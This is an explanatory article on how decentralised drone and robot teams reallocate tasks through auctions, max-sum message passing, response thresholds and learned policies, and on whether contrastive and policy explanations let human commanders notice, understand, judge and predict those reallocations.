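# Can commanders understand why self-organising agents reallocate tasks?

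## How agents reallocate tasks without a central controller

Multi-robot task allocation is the problem of deciding which robot in a team does which task. In a centralised system, one planner collects the position and status of every robot, works out the assignments and sends them back. In a decentralised system, each robot, or agent, runs the same procedure on its own computer, exchanges short messages with the neighbours it can reach, and chooses its own next task. Engineers call this procedure a decentralised coordination algorithm and develop such algorithms for search and rescue, warehouse logistics, environmental monitoring and drone missions.

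The main reason to do without a central planner is poor radio contact with the base. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) point out in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* that vehicles with better links to each other than to their base can respond faster by planning among themselves. The drawback is that no robot has complete information. Lott and Honary (2026) note in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* that robots working from inconsistent information may claim the same task, repeat each other's work or take poor routes.

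The commander responsible for the mission supervises the agents as a group, or swarm, and can intervene. Eventually, the commander will see an agent leave its task without being ordered to. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues, 2018) explains how this happens, using the example of park rangers who check on alerts with drones. A ranger sends a request to a drone within radio range. On its way, the drone meets an idle drone that is flying back to look for work. The two exchange positions and task lists, the idle drone takes over the request, and the first drone turns back to collect new ones. The ranger sees her drone returning without having done the job, although nothing has gone wrong.

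### Four drones and four tasks

In this example, four drones, A to D, can each do one of four tasks, T1 to T4. A drone's score for a task is the task's value minus the time the drone needs to get there.

| Drone | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 14 | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The best division sends A to T1, B to T2, C to T3 and D to T4, for a total of 65. C gets only its second-best task because B is worth more on T2 than C is.

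### Auctions

In an auction, agents bid for tasks according to how well they could do them, and the best bid wins. One of the oldest versions, the contract net, needs an auctioneer, an agent that announces a task and receives all the bids for it. The auctioneer awards the task to the best bidder, which reports back when it has finished. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey, describes a similar robot system in which the auctioneer also monitors the work, which gives the team some protection if the winner breaks down.

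Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, did away with the auctioneer. Their consensus-based auction algorithm is for agents that hold one task at a time. On the four drones it runs like this:

1. Every drone bids on the task it scores highest. A bids 18 on T1, B bids 17 on T2, C bids 14 on T2 and D bids 20 on T4.
2. Every drone sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for each task, with the name of the bidder. When a drone receives a higher bid than the one in its own table, it copies it in.
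3. C receives B's 17 for T2, gives the task up and bids again. T1 and T4 already carry bids that C cannot beat, so it takes T3 with 10.
4. The tables stop changing and the drones fly.

They have reached the total of 65, though no drone has computed it.

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), from the same paper, lets each agent queue up several tasks. An agent builds its bundle one task at a time, choosing whichever adds the most value given the tasks already in it, and then compares bids with its neighbours. If it loses a task, it must also release every task it added afterwards, because it scored those assuming it would also do the lost one. A single lost bid can therefore reopen several tasks for bidding, including some that no other agent had contested.

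Choi and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, the agents reach a conflict-free assignment. Johnson and colleagues report that this assignment is guaranteed to score at least half of the best possible, and cite tests that came within 93% of the optimum. CBBA is still a common baseline. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) keeps CBBA's two phases but has agents bid on clusters of nearby tasks instead. An agent can claim a whole cluster, take part of it, or contest it when another agent holds it.

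The original CBBA required agents to synchronise their bid comparisons. Johnson and colleagues let each agent build its bundle and compare bids on its own schedule, using timestamps to determine which of two conflicting bids is newer. About thirty rules determine what an agent does with an incoming bid, such as adopting it, keeping its own or clearing the entry, and whether it passes anything on. When eight agents divided 35 tasks this way, the heavy traffic lasted about a tenth of a second, and the agents sent 956 messages in total. Nobody could follow that exchange live, and a log would preserve it only as a long list of who outbid whom.

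### Message passing

Another family of methods searches for the allocation with the best total score for the whole team. The usual model is the distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP). *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) defines a DCOP as a set of agents, a set of variables, the values that each variable can take, a set of constraints that assign costs to combinations of values, and a mapping from variables to the agents that control them. The aim is to find the combination of values with the lowest total cost. In the drone example, each drone controls one variable, its task. The cost of a choice is its score with a minus sign, and two drones on the same task incur an infinite cost.

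Max-sum is one algorithm for such problems. Farinelli, Rogers and colleagues (2008), in *Decentralised Coordination of Low-Power Embedded Devices Using the Max-Sum Algorithm*, developed it for small devices of the sort that do environmental sensing. It maximises a sum of utilities, which is the same problem with the sign reversed, and it runs on a graph that links variables to functions, each function scoring some combination of variables. The agents exchange two kinds of message, which *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025) sets out:

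- From a variable to a function goes a list with one figure per option. Each figure is the sum of what the variable last received for that option from all its other functions, plus a constant.
- From a function to a variable goes a list of the same length. For each option of that variable, the figure is the highest value that the function can reach over all choices of the other variables, with their messages added in.

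After some rounds, each agent adds up the figures for each of its options and picks the one with the highest total. If the messages settle on the right values, B's totals in the four-drone example are 59 for T1, 65 for T2, 61 for T3 and 52 for T4. Each total is the best the whole team can achieve with B on that task. B's bid of 17 for T2, by contrast, reflects B's own position but not what C could do there instead.

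Max-sum finds the exact optimum on a graph without loops, but loops appear as soon as three agents each coordinate with the other two. The four drones compete for the same four tasks, so their graph has many loops. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the messages are not guaranteed in general to settle on a graph with loops. Engineers then damp the messages to steady them.

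Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues chose max-sum for their drones partly because, they argue, collective behaviour is easier to predict and reason about when it comes from one explicit function than when it emerges from separate rules for each agent. That is plausible for an engineer who has the function and time to evaluate it, but less so for a ranger looking at a map. The drones exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, hand over tasks according to the result, and immediately start another cycle with updated positions. The team accepted rougher decisions so that the drones could make them more often, reasoning that new requests would soon invalidate any careful plan. A task can therefore move to another drone again one cycle later. Researchers have since put a human commander in charge of drones that coordinate by max-sum.

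### Response thresholds and learned policies

Agents can also divide work with hardly any communication. Biologists use response thresholds to model how ants and bees divide labour, and roboticists have borrowed the idea. Each task has a stimulus that grows while no agent attends to it, such as the time since a drone last visited an area. Each agent has a threshold for each type of task. At every step, it senses the stimulus and starts the task with a probability that rises as the stimulus grows relative to the threshold. A common formula for this probability is s²/(s² + θ²), where s is the stimulus and θ the threshold. The probability is one half when the two are equal and four fifths when the stimulus is twice the threshold. Once an agent starts work, the stimulus falls and other agents become less likely to join.

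When drones use thresholds instead of bids, none compares itself with another. Drone C might leave T3 because the stimulus at T2 had grown and its random draw led it to switch, but an identical drone beside it might have stayed.

In a learned policy, a neural network trained in simulation picks the task. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such policy, CommHG, for robots that share a few human supervisors. At each decision, the network scores every task using the robot's own state, the public list of tasks, and the reports the robot has received from peers and operators, each marked with its age. The robot then keeps its task, switches or goes idle. It also chooses whether to broadcast to its neighbours and which operator, if any, to ask for information.

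During training, a second network, the critic, has access to the full state of the simulation and rates the robots' decisions against a shared reward. This reward is the value of completed tasks, discounted after the deadline, minus penalties for unfinished tasks and coordination failures. During the mission, each robot has only its own observations and the messages that reached it, so an old report may send it to a task that another robot has already finished. The score behind that move is a network output, and it isn't in a unit that a commander could check against a map. Yuan and colleagues tested the method in simulation with up to 16 robots, 6 humans and 112 tasks.

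A method can combine these families. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents one that learns the values of joint actions from experience and then uses max-sum to choose among them.

### What sets off a reallocation

Most task reallocations happen because the team loses an agent, a new task appears, an estimate changes, or a message arrives late or not at all.

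When an agent fails, the others must remove its bids from their tables before they can reassign its tasks. Otherwise, those bids keep beating the bids of working agents. Johnson and colleagues tested the arrival of new tasks most closely. They gave the agents ten tasks and then released one more every 0.2 seconds. Each new task triggered about 50 messages, and the network fell silent again in just under 0.1 seconds. When a new task arrived every 0.05 seconds, the network was almost never silent. At that rate, the team as a whole never reaches a final plan, and each agent has to decide when its own part is settled by checking whether it has gone long enough without relevant news. A commander who waits for the agents to finish before judging the result may therefore never get a final plan to judge.

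Changed estimates are harder to see from outside than failures or new tasks. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes drones that fly lower and slower when their cameras detect mist. In a team that scores tasks by travel time, a drone could lose its task just because it slowed down, and the commander would find no failure or new task to explain the change. Johnson and colleagues also let a single agent drop its entire bundle and rebuild it when its local situation changes sharply, while the rest of the fleet carries on.

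Lost messages can also cause reallocations. Lott and Honary tested this in a benchmark where, in one part, four stationary simulated robots divided ten targets among themselves. An allocation counted as stable if every target had exactly one robot, the same division appeared at three checks in a row, and it then lasted ten more rounds. With asynchronous CBBA, the robots reached a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials when every message arrived. When half of the messages were lost, they found a complete division in 35 trials and kept it in 9. Two other methods still succeeded in all 100 trials. In one, each robot plans for its neighbours as well as itself and checks its predictions against their messages. The other, a matching method, could not be affected by message loss in this test, because its robots computed the whole assignment from identical starting data and sent no allocation messages.

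Agents can reallocate tasks without any event to prompt the change, even when communication is perfect. In trials with perfect communication, a method called Performance Impact, which values a task by what it adds to a robot's route, found a complete division of tasks in 97 trials but held it in only 70. In the other 27, the robots kept reshuffling tasks or failed to settle within the limit, although they were not moving, no target had appeared and no message had been lost.

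Once robots move, they rerun the allocation often. With four robots, ten targets and perfect message delivery, Lott and Honary counted between 67 and 132 runs per mission, depending on the method. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lists four triggers for a run in a similar set-up: delivered messages, completed tasks, tasks that have become invalid, and a robot's recovery from a local problem. In the version of CBBA in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026), robots compare bids whenever a bundle changes and also at regular intervals.

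### Drone D fails

Now suppose D fails, and A, B and C hold a new greedy auction in which the highest remaining bid wins each time. With D's bid of 20 removed, A's bid of 18 for T1 is the highest, so A keeps T1. B's bid of 17 for T2 is next, so B keeps T2. C bids 10 for T3 and 8 for T4, so it keeps T3. No agent changes task, the winning bids total 45, and the team abandons T4.

A better allocation keeps A on T1 and moves B to T4 for 15 and C to T2 for 14. The total is 47, and the team abandons T3 instead. The auction misses this allocation because B's highest bid is still on T2, but max-sum can find it if the messages settle. D's failure lowers B's figures for T1, T2 and T3 by 20, to 39, 45 and 41. It lowers the figure for T4 by only 5, to 47, because with B on T4 the best D could have done was 5 elsewhere. T4 is now B's highest figure, so B moves there.

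A commander who knows only that D has failed will immediately understand B's move, because B took over D's task. C's move will look like a fault to her. C left T3 with nobody on it, although nothing had happened there, and went to T2, which B had been handling well, rather than to the task D dropped.

C moves to T2 because B has left it. C always scored more on T2 than on T3, and took T3 only because B outbid it for T2. C gains 4 by switching and B loses 2 by going to T4, so the team's total rises by 2. Until C hears that T2 is free, it stays on T3 and the total is 43, which is lower than if no agent had moved. A display that gave C's reason as "D failed" would be accurate but almost useless, because it would leave out B's move.

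### What counts as understanding the change

"Does the commander understand?" covers four separate abilities, and a person can have one of them without the others. For the 47-point allocation they look like this:

| Ability | Question for the commander | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Which drones have a new task? | B and C |
| Knowing its cause | Why did C leave T3? | B left T2 to cover T4, and C scores more on T2 |
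| Judging whether it is right | Would the team do better with C back on T3? | No, 43 against 47 |
| Predicting the next one | If B fails too, who moves? | Nobody |

In the last answer, A and C are the only drones left, and they stay where they are because that gives the best total, 32. Most people would miss this because D's failure moved two drones, so they would expect another failure to move at least one.

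Someone can also know why a drone changed its task without knowing whether the change was right. In one of the scenarios that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed to students, a drone mistakes a ball for a person and starts to track it. A student may know that the drone changed course because it identified something as a person, but needs to look at the video to judge whether it should be tracking anything.

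Researchers who study human operators have an older term for much of this, situation awareness. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang use Mica Endsley's three levels of it: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding why it is in its current state, and projecting how it could develop. Noticing, knowing the cause and predicting fit these levels fairly well. Judging has no level of its own. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang treat it as something operators do with their understanding, so it is easy to leave out of a test.

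The best-known test is also Endsley's. Participants supervise a simulated mission. At moments they cannot predict, the experimenter freezes it, blanks the screens and asks where drone C is, what it is doing and which task it will take next. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record, so the score does not depend on how well participants think they are doing. However, the stops interrupt the work, the answers depend on memory, and a real mission cannot be frozen. For questions of judgement, the experimenter also needs a standard to mark against. Anyone can compute the best allocation for four drones, but there may be no agreed answer for forty drones with scores that change every second.

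When a commander asks about a change herself, she tends to ask a contrastive question about why one thing happened and not another. Rachmut and colleagues give the general form as why solution A instead of an alternative B, and the answer compares the two. She first has to specify the alternative. If she asks why C is on T2 and not on T3, with everyone else where they are now, the answer compares 47 with 43. If she means to ask why the drones did not all stay put, it compares 47 with 45. If the agents have stopped short of the best allocation, there may be no comparison that favours their choice.

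Understanding a reallocation is different from trusting it. A commander can approve every reallocation without being able to explain any of them, and people tend to do this. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without question while ignoring evidence against it. Better understanding can lower trust, and sometimes it should. A commander who worked through the greedy auction's 45 points would see that the drones had passed up a better allocation, and she would have good reason to override them. Questionnaires about operators' confidence and counts of how often they let a change stand therefore don't measure any of the four abilities.

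## Theory: when a reallocation can be explained

Rachmut and colleagues formalised the contrastive question. Their model, the Explainable DCOP, consists of a DCOP, the solution the agents reached, and a query. The query gives some of the variables different values and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, "Why is C on T2 and not on T3?" changes one variable, while "Why didn't B stay on T2 and C on T3?" changes two.

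The reply is a contrastive explanation, which compares the costs of the solution with the costs of the alternative. It is valid if the alternative costs at least as much as the solution. In an example with three variables, the solution costs 2 and the alternative costs 5, so the explanation is valid. The agents can shorten it by including only enough of the alternative's costs to add up to 3, and replying that the alternative would cost at least 3, which is already more than 2.

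The short form works only if no cost is negative, because otherwise the omitted costs could bring the sum back down. The drones' costs were negated scores, so they need adjusting. If the cost of a choice is 20 minus its score, no cost is negative and the best allocation stays the same. After D fails, the best allocation has A on T1, B on T4 and C on T2. B costs 5 and C costs 6, a total of 11. Suppose the commander asks why B isn't on T3 and C on T4 instead. C alone would cost 12 on T4, which is already more than 11, so the reply doesn't need to mention B.

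A tie also counts as valid. If two drones could do a task equally well and the commander asks why one of them got it, she will receive two equal costs. That answer is true but omits the reason for the choice, which was probably a tie-breaking rule such as picking the drone with the lower serial number.

### Which questions have a valid answer

A solution is k-optimal if no change to k or fewer variables would improve it. Rachmut and colleagues prove that a valid explanation exists whenever the solution is k-optimal and the query changes at most k variables. Validity requires only that the query's alternative cost at least as much as the solution. The alternative differs from the solution in at most k variables, so if it cost less, the solution would not be k-optimal. The explanation can leave out costs that involve none of the changed variables, because they are the same for both.

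Conversely, if a solution is not k-optimal, some change to k or fewer variables would improve it, and a question about that change has no valid answer.

After D's failure, the greedy auction left A on T1, B on T2 and C on T3, for a total of 45. The commander can ask nine questions that move a single drone. Six of them would put two drones on the same task, at infinite cost. The other three would send a drone to T4, the only free task, and all three alternatives score less than 45. Moving two drones at once is different:

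| Question about the greedy result | Score now | Score of the alternative | Valid answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why isn't A on T4? | 45 | 33 | Yes |
| Why isn't B on T4? | 45 | 43 | Yes |
| Why isn't C on T4? | 45 | 43 | Yes |
| Why isn't B on T4 and C on T2? | 45 | 47 | No |

The greedy result is therefore 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. Three drones with four options each have 64 combinations, so the commander could ask about 63 alternatives. There is a valid answer for every alternative except the one that scores 47.

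If each drone holds one task and the scores stay fixed, a greedy auction always passes the one-drone questions, because no drone could have scored more on a task left free at the end. Any such task was also free when the drone won its own, so the drone would have bid on the higher-scoring task first.

This makes questions about a single drone a weak check. Suppose the commander rightly suspects that B should cover T4 and C should take T2. If she asks why B isn't on T4, she is told that the total would fall to 43. If she asks why C isn't on T2, she is told that B is already there. Both answers are correct, but they would probably lead her to drop her idea.

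Whether a valid explanation is guaranteed also depends on what the commander asks. When several drones change tasks, she will often want to know why they didn't keep their old ones. Answering means considering an alternative that changes one variable for each drone that switched. If five drones pass tasks along a chain, the solution must be 5-optimal to guarantee her a valid answer.

The computation needed for such guarantees grows quickly with the number of drones moved at once. With forty drones and forty tasks, there are 1,560 ways to move one drone and about 586 million ways to move three. The drones could check the first set between decisions but could hardly check the second. Answering a single question takes only one comparison, so a system can offer to answer any question without knowing beforehand whether the answer will support what the drones did.

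### When there is no valid answer

If the commander asks why the greedy drones didn't assign B to T4 and C to T2, the system should show her that her alternative scores 47 and the current allocation 45, and let her order the change. A bad system would pick out a true statement that supports the current allocation, such as that B scores 17 on T2 and only 15 on T4. She would take this as a reason, although it leaves out the gain from moving C to T2.

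The system can also tell the commander that the drones missed the better allocation because each bid only on its own best task. This is the cause of the allocation but doesn't justify it. She then knows why the drones chose it and that they could do better.

Whether she should order the change depends on more than the two points. The scores include travel time, so they shift as the drones fly. After B has flown towards T2 for ten seconds, it may be so close that the old allocation is now better. The system should therefore compare current scores and warn her when a score comes from an old message.

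A valid answer is also limited, because it compares only what the costs include. Suppose the commander has just heard that someone at T4 is injured, but the value the drones use for T4 hasn't been updated. The answer that moving B there lowers the total from 45 to 43 would be valid, but she would be right to move B anyway. She should also correct the value of T4 so that the drones don't move B back.

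### Collecting the reasons

No single agent holds all the costs that a comparison needs, so Rachmut and colleagues designed an algorithm, CEDAR, to collect them. The agent handling the question sends a request to the agents whose variables would change under the alternative. They reply with their costs under the solution and under the alternative. The first agent totals the solution's costs, then separately adds up costs from the alternative until that total is at least as high. Taking the largest costs first gives the shortest explanation. If all the alternative's costs total less than the solution's, there is no valid explanation. Some variants of CEDAR are faster but return longer explanations.

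CEDAR assumes that no message is lost, which is unrealistic for teams that have no central planner because their radio links are poor. An agent that waits for a lost reply will either never answer or answer without it.

Answering without an agent's reply can produce a false explanation. Take the question about B on T4 and C on T2 again, with costs counted as 20 minus the score. B and C now cost 3 and 10, a total of 13. In the alternative they would cost 5 and 6, a total of 11, so there is no valid explanation. If C's reply is lost, only B's costs remain, 3 now and 5 in the alternative. The current allocation then appears better, and the commander receives an explanation that is false once C's costs are included.

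If only the alternative's costs are missing, its sum comes out too low, and the agent may miss a valid explanation. If costs of the current solution are missing, the agent may give an invalid one. A cautious version of CEDAR would therefore not answer until it had every cost of the current solution, but could answer with some of the alternative's costs missing.

Replies can also go out of date. If B replies before a reallocation and C replies after it, the sum is for an allocation that the drones never adopted. The Explainable DCOP contains one fixed solution, so a system for moving drones would have to save a copy of the allocation and show the commander when it was saved.

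### How often a valid answer exists

Rachmut and colleagues tested how often their agents could find a valid explanation. For one set of queries, they gave the chosen variables random alternative values. For another, they used the best alternative values, which make the strongest case against the solution. With ten agents and 1-optimal solutions, the results for the best alternatives were as follows:

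| Variables changed by the query | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with a valid explanation | 100% | 86% | 79% | 78% | 81% |

The 100% for one variable follows from the theorem. The theorem gives no guarantee for larger queries, and between 14% and 22% of them had no valid explanation. When the alternative values were random, every query had a valid explanation, because a random alternative is rarely better than a solution that agents have worked on. Every query about an optimal solution also had a valid explanation, as the theorem requires.

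A commander's questions would fall somewhere between these two sets, because she doesn't choose alternatives at random but can't work out the best one in her head. The better she knows the mission, the closer her alternatives will come to the best. An experienced commander would therefore find explanations missing more often than a novice would, and a demonstration with arbitrary questions would hide the problem.

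The same team recruited 130 people to compare shorter and longer explanations of meeting schedules, and analysed the answers of 127. Depending on the comparison, between 64.1% and 81.0% preferred the shorter explanation. Participants didn't have to show that they had understood either version. Scheduling a meeting is also a familiar problem, and the schedule stays the same while people read about it.

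*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions, whose full explanations for an action can be long. Contrastive explanations were significantly shorter, and their median length did not grow with that of the full explanation. Participants' preference for them depended on the scenario, but there was stronger evidence that they raised trust, confidence in the system and participants' ratings of their own understanding. These measures record participants' opinions and do not test what they understood.

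In some of the scenarios, participants given no explanation were more confident that the system had behaved correctly than those given a full one. Long explanations may have confused people or given them good reasons for doubt. The paper warns that poor or overlong explanations may reduce trust. It also recommends letting users name the alternative themselves, so that the comparison matches what they expected to happen. Explainable DCOPs are designed to let users do this through the query.

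### Policies that agents have learned

Everything so far depends on costs that the agents can list. A learned policy need not contain any.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drew their explanations from observed behaviour instead. In one of their examples, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. To answer the question "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the method works like this:

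1. It runs the trained policy in simulation and records what the robots do in each situation.
2. It describes every situation by yes-or-no features that the user has chosen, such as whether the drone has detected the victim, and merges situations with the same features.
3. It separates the situations in which the drone rescues the victim from those in which it doesn't.
4. It looks for the shortest combination of features that tells the two groups apart, and turns it into a sentence.

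In the example, the merged record had 63 situations and 577 transitions between them. The plain version of the method gave the answer that the drone rescues the victim when it has detected the victim and one of the ground robots has not detected the fire, or has not detected the obstacle. Boggess and colleagues regarded the fire and the obstacle as irrelevant to a rescue, so they added a filter that keeps only the robots and features that matter for the task and ensures that the answer mentions any robot whose help the task requires. For 19 warehouse robots, the filter also cut the time needed to answer a "when" question from more than an hour to less than four seconds.

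However, the filter reflects what the designers know about rescues, not what the network has learned. The network may have learned to hold back when a ground robot detects a fire. If so, the strange answer was more accurate, and the filter removed the part that a commander most needed to know.

In a study with 116 participants, people answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the plain ones. A typical question showed a map and asked whether, based on the explanation, a robot would rescue the victim there. Participants who answered correctly could apply the explanation to a new case, but their answers don't show whether the explanation matched the network.

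The 2022 method also treats the team's policy as a single function of the states of all robots. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) drops this assumption. Each robot has its own policy, sees only nearby grid cells, and records only the tasks it took part in. The robots share no clock, so the order in which two robots finished different tasks may be unknown.

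The newer method joins the robots' task lists into one diagram at the tasks that robots did together. The order of two tasks is known only if a path leads from one to the other. The explanations use "must" for conditions that the diagrams establish and "may" for those they leave open. For example, if robots 2 and 4 are to complete task C, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be.

This separation shows that sometimes little can be said with certainty. For nine search-and-rescue robots with seven tasks, the method found nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, it found no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones, because the robots worked so independently. Boggess and colleagues compared this with an older method for single robots, which they applied to each robot separately before merging the results. For the same warehouse, the older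 method produced 267 conditions and presented all of them as certain. A commander couldn't use either list in the seconds she has, and the older method's list would also mislead her.

People did better with the newer method in two small studies. Twenty participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with its summaries and 3.1 with those of the older method. Another 21 predicted the robots' behaviour more accurately with the newer explanations on all three types of question: when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. Both studies compared one kind of explanation with another, so they don't show how well people would have predicted the robots' behaviour with no explanation.

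Even a good answer of this kind describes what the robots usually do, while the commander wants to know why one robot left its task just now. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, noticed this problem in the 2022 method, whose answers seem to explain a particular event but actually describe likely courses of events. With decentralised robots, there may hardly be a usual course of events. In 100 simulated missions with nine search-and-rescue robots, no two produced the same diagram.

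### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reason that produced the behaviour, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Winikoff and colleagues call faithfulness "veracity" and warn that invented reasons can be worse than none. They describe two tests for it. An engineer can change the stated reason and see whether the behaviour changes with it. She can also look for two situations where every factor in the explanation is the same but the system behaves differently. Such a pair shows that the explanation has left something out.

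Winikoff and colleagues rate the 2022 explanations of learned policies as reliable, arguing that they come directly from the module that produces the behaviour. This seems too generous, because Boggess and colleagues themselves write that their methods don't depend on how the learning system works inside and need only observed samples. The explanations could therefore describe a pattern in what the robots do accurately without giving the reason they do it.

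Contrastive explanations of an allocation can also fail the first test. In the four-drone example, before D fails, the auction puts B on T2 and C on T3 for a total score of 65. If the commander asks why B isn't on T3 and C on T2, "65 against 61" is a valid explanation, because the alternative scores 61. If B's score for T3 were 16 instead of 9, the alternative would score 68 and that explanation would no longer hold. But the drones would still do the same thing, because B would still bid 17 on T2 and C still couldn't beat that bid.

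The comparison "65 against 61" therefore justified the auction's result but did not cause it. The cause was B's bid of 17 against C's 14, which a log of the bids would contain. The same explanation is faithful for max-sum, because its agents compare totals for the whole team. If the messages settle, raising B's score for T3 does send B to T3 and C to T2. A commander who read the explanation couldn't tell which algorithm was running until the scores changed and the drones failed to move as she expected.

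Learned policies have no log of bids to consult. Yuan and colleagues describe a reallocation by their learned policy, CommHG. Robot R1 plans to do a difficult task, J2, with support from a simulated operator, H1, because an old report shows H1 as available. When the support doesn't arrive, R1 queries H1 and learns that H1 is busy helping another robot. R1 then switches to J1, a task it can do alone. The obvious explanation is that R1 switched because H1 was busy.

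Other explanations fit the same events. R1's information got older while R1 waited, and the network takes the age of information into account. The reply may also have contained more than H1's status, since an operator's reply in CommHG can include a tip about one task. Yuan and colleagues state that these tips feed into the task scores, whereas they describe operators' status reports mainly as an input to the choice of whom to query. If the reply contained a tip about J1 or J2, the tip could have caused the switch.

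Yuan and colleagues tested a version of the policy that cannot send queries to operators. Teams using this version completed less of the mission's value on average, and the gap widened as communication got worse. This is good evidence that queries help the team, but averages over many missions don't show whether R1 would still have switched if the reply had been different. Yuan and colleagues don't report rerunning the episode with the reply removed or altered.

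Such a test would not be difficult, because CommHG's robots keep no hidden memory between decisions, and the network's input includes explicit records of everything they have learned from messages. An engineer could save R1's input at the moment of the switch, change H1's status from busy to free, and run the network again. If R1 now prefers J2, the obvious explanation is faithful. If it still prefers J1, she could restore H1's status and change the tip or the age of the reports instead. The test needs only the saved input, so it would also work after a real mission that nobody can repeat. The network is small enough that a robot could run the check itself before sending its commander a reason.

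## Surveys: what experts would ask a swarm

A contrastive explanation can answer almost any question about an allocation, but designers still need to know which questions people will ask. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked people who study and build swarms what questions they would have.

Naiseh and colleagues recruited through two British mailing lists, one for researchers on multi-agent systems and one for a research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. Thirty-two people opened the online questionnaire. They excluded four who had worked on swarms for less than a year and two who didn't finish. Of the remaining 26, twelve were researchers, six were doctoral students, two were lecturers and six worked in industry. Sixteen had no more than five years' experience.

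The questionnaire described a hurricane that had trapped people under debris. A swarm of drones had to find the survivors, assess their condition and advise where to send ground vehicles. Participants then saw pictures of two failures. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to its destination. In the other, it missed some of the casualties in the search area. Participants explained what might have happened and wrote down the questions they would ask to debug the failure. Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories:

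| Category | Typical question | Explanations | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | What percentage of the agents agree? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | How well synchronised are the agents? | 19 | 6 |
| Scheduling | Why does this cluster have this task? | 14 | 8 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Architecture and design | What is the response threshold function? | 5 | 6 |

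The figures count mentions of each category, not the number of people who mentioned it. Communication and hardware make up 35 of the 100 explanations but only 11 of the 57 questions. Participants often blamed a weak communication link or a poor sensor but seldom asked about one. A swarm that only answered their questions would therefore rarely mention some of the causes they considered likely.

The explanations were guesses, since participants had little more than a picture to go on. One thought the stopped swarm was recharging as planned, another that it was avoiding obstacles, and a third that some robots were waiting for slower ones. In any of these cases, the swarm was working properly and a commander should probably have left it alone, but she might have needed to step in if the agents had stopped because they couldn't agree.

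The first author did the coding, and the team met several times to check and revise the categories. Some boundaries are hard to follow. "Communication is limited between agents" counts as communication, "robots have limited communication links" as design, and a question about bandwidth as hardware. *Trustworthy UAV relationships* (Parnell, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) reports a check in which two experienced raters recoded about a tenth of the interviews with drone operators. Before discussing their differences, each rater agreed with the first coder only about 40% of the time. That scheme had 29 codes, which makes disagreement more likely than with six. Even so, the gap between 16 explanations for hardware and 14 for scheduling means little.

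### Questions about who does what

The scheduling category is closest to task reallocation. Some participants explained the missed casualties by saying that another cluster (group of robots) should have found them, or that the original plan had assigned too few robots. They asked why a certain number of agents were searching an area, and they also asked a contrastive question, why one cluster was better than another for a task.

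One participant instead asked what would happen if a cluster did one task rather than another. The answer can differ from the answer to the corresponding "why not" question. Suppose that, after D's failure, the four-drone team has A on T1, B on T4 and C on T2, for a total of 47. If the commander asks why C isn't on T3, the system compares 47 with 43, the total if C moved to T3 while A and B stayed where they are. If she asks what would happen if she ordered C to T3, the system must recalculate the allocation with C fixed there. B would then do best to return to T2, for a total of 45, and the team would abandon T4. A commander who is about to override the drones needs this second answer, because she would otherwise not expect B to move.

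None of the scheduling questions that Naiseh and colleagues discuss is about why a task moved from one agent to another, which is unsurprising because neither failure was a reallocation. They also left out multi-robot systems that have explicit goals and whose agents carry out both individual and group plans, a category that arguably includes drones that bid for their own lists of tasks. The eight scheduling questions therefore can't show how often a commander would ask about a reallocation.

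The participants also had no mission to run and no deadline, and they never received answers to their questions. A commander has to decide whether to let a change stand, rather than debug the system as an engineer would. Designers can use the survey as a list of questions that experts think of, but it doesn't show whether the answers would help.

### How many agents agreed

The most common questions were about consensus. Participants wanted to know how many robots had detected the casualties, which features of a casualty the robots agreed on, whether one opinion dominated and how it would develop. People rarely ask such questions about a single robot. Naiseh and colleagues connect them with the idea that a swarm can be seen as one entity that decides by pooling its members' findings.

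When a swarm reports a casualty, the number of robots that agree can be good evidence. Ten drones that have each seen the person with their own cameras are more convincing than one. But if nine of them only accepted the first drone's report, their agreement adds nothing, so the commander also needs to know how many saw the person independently.

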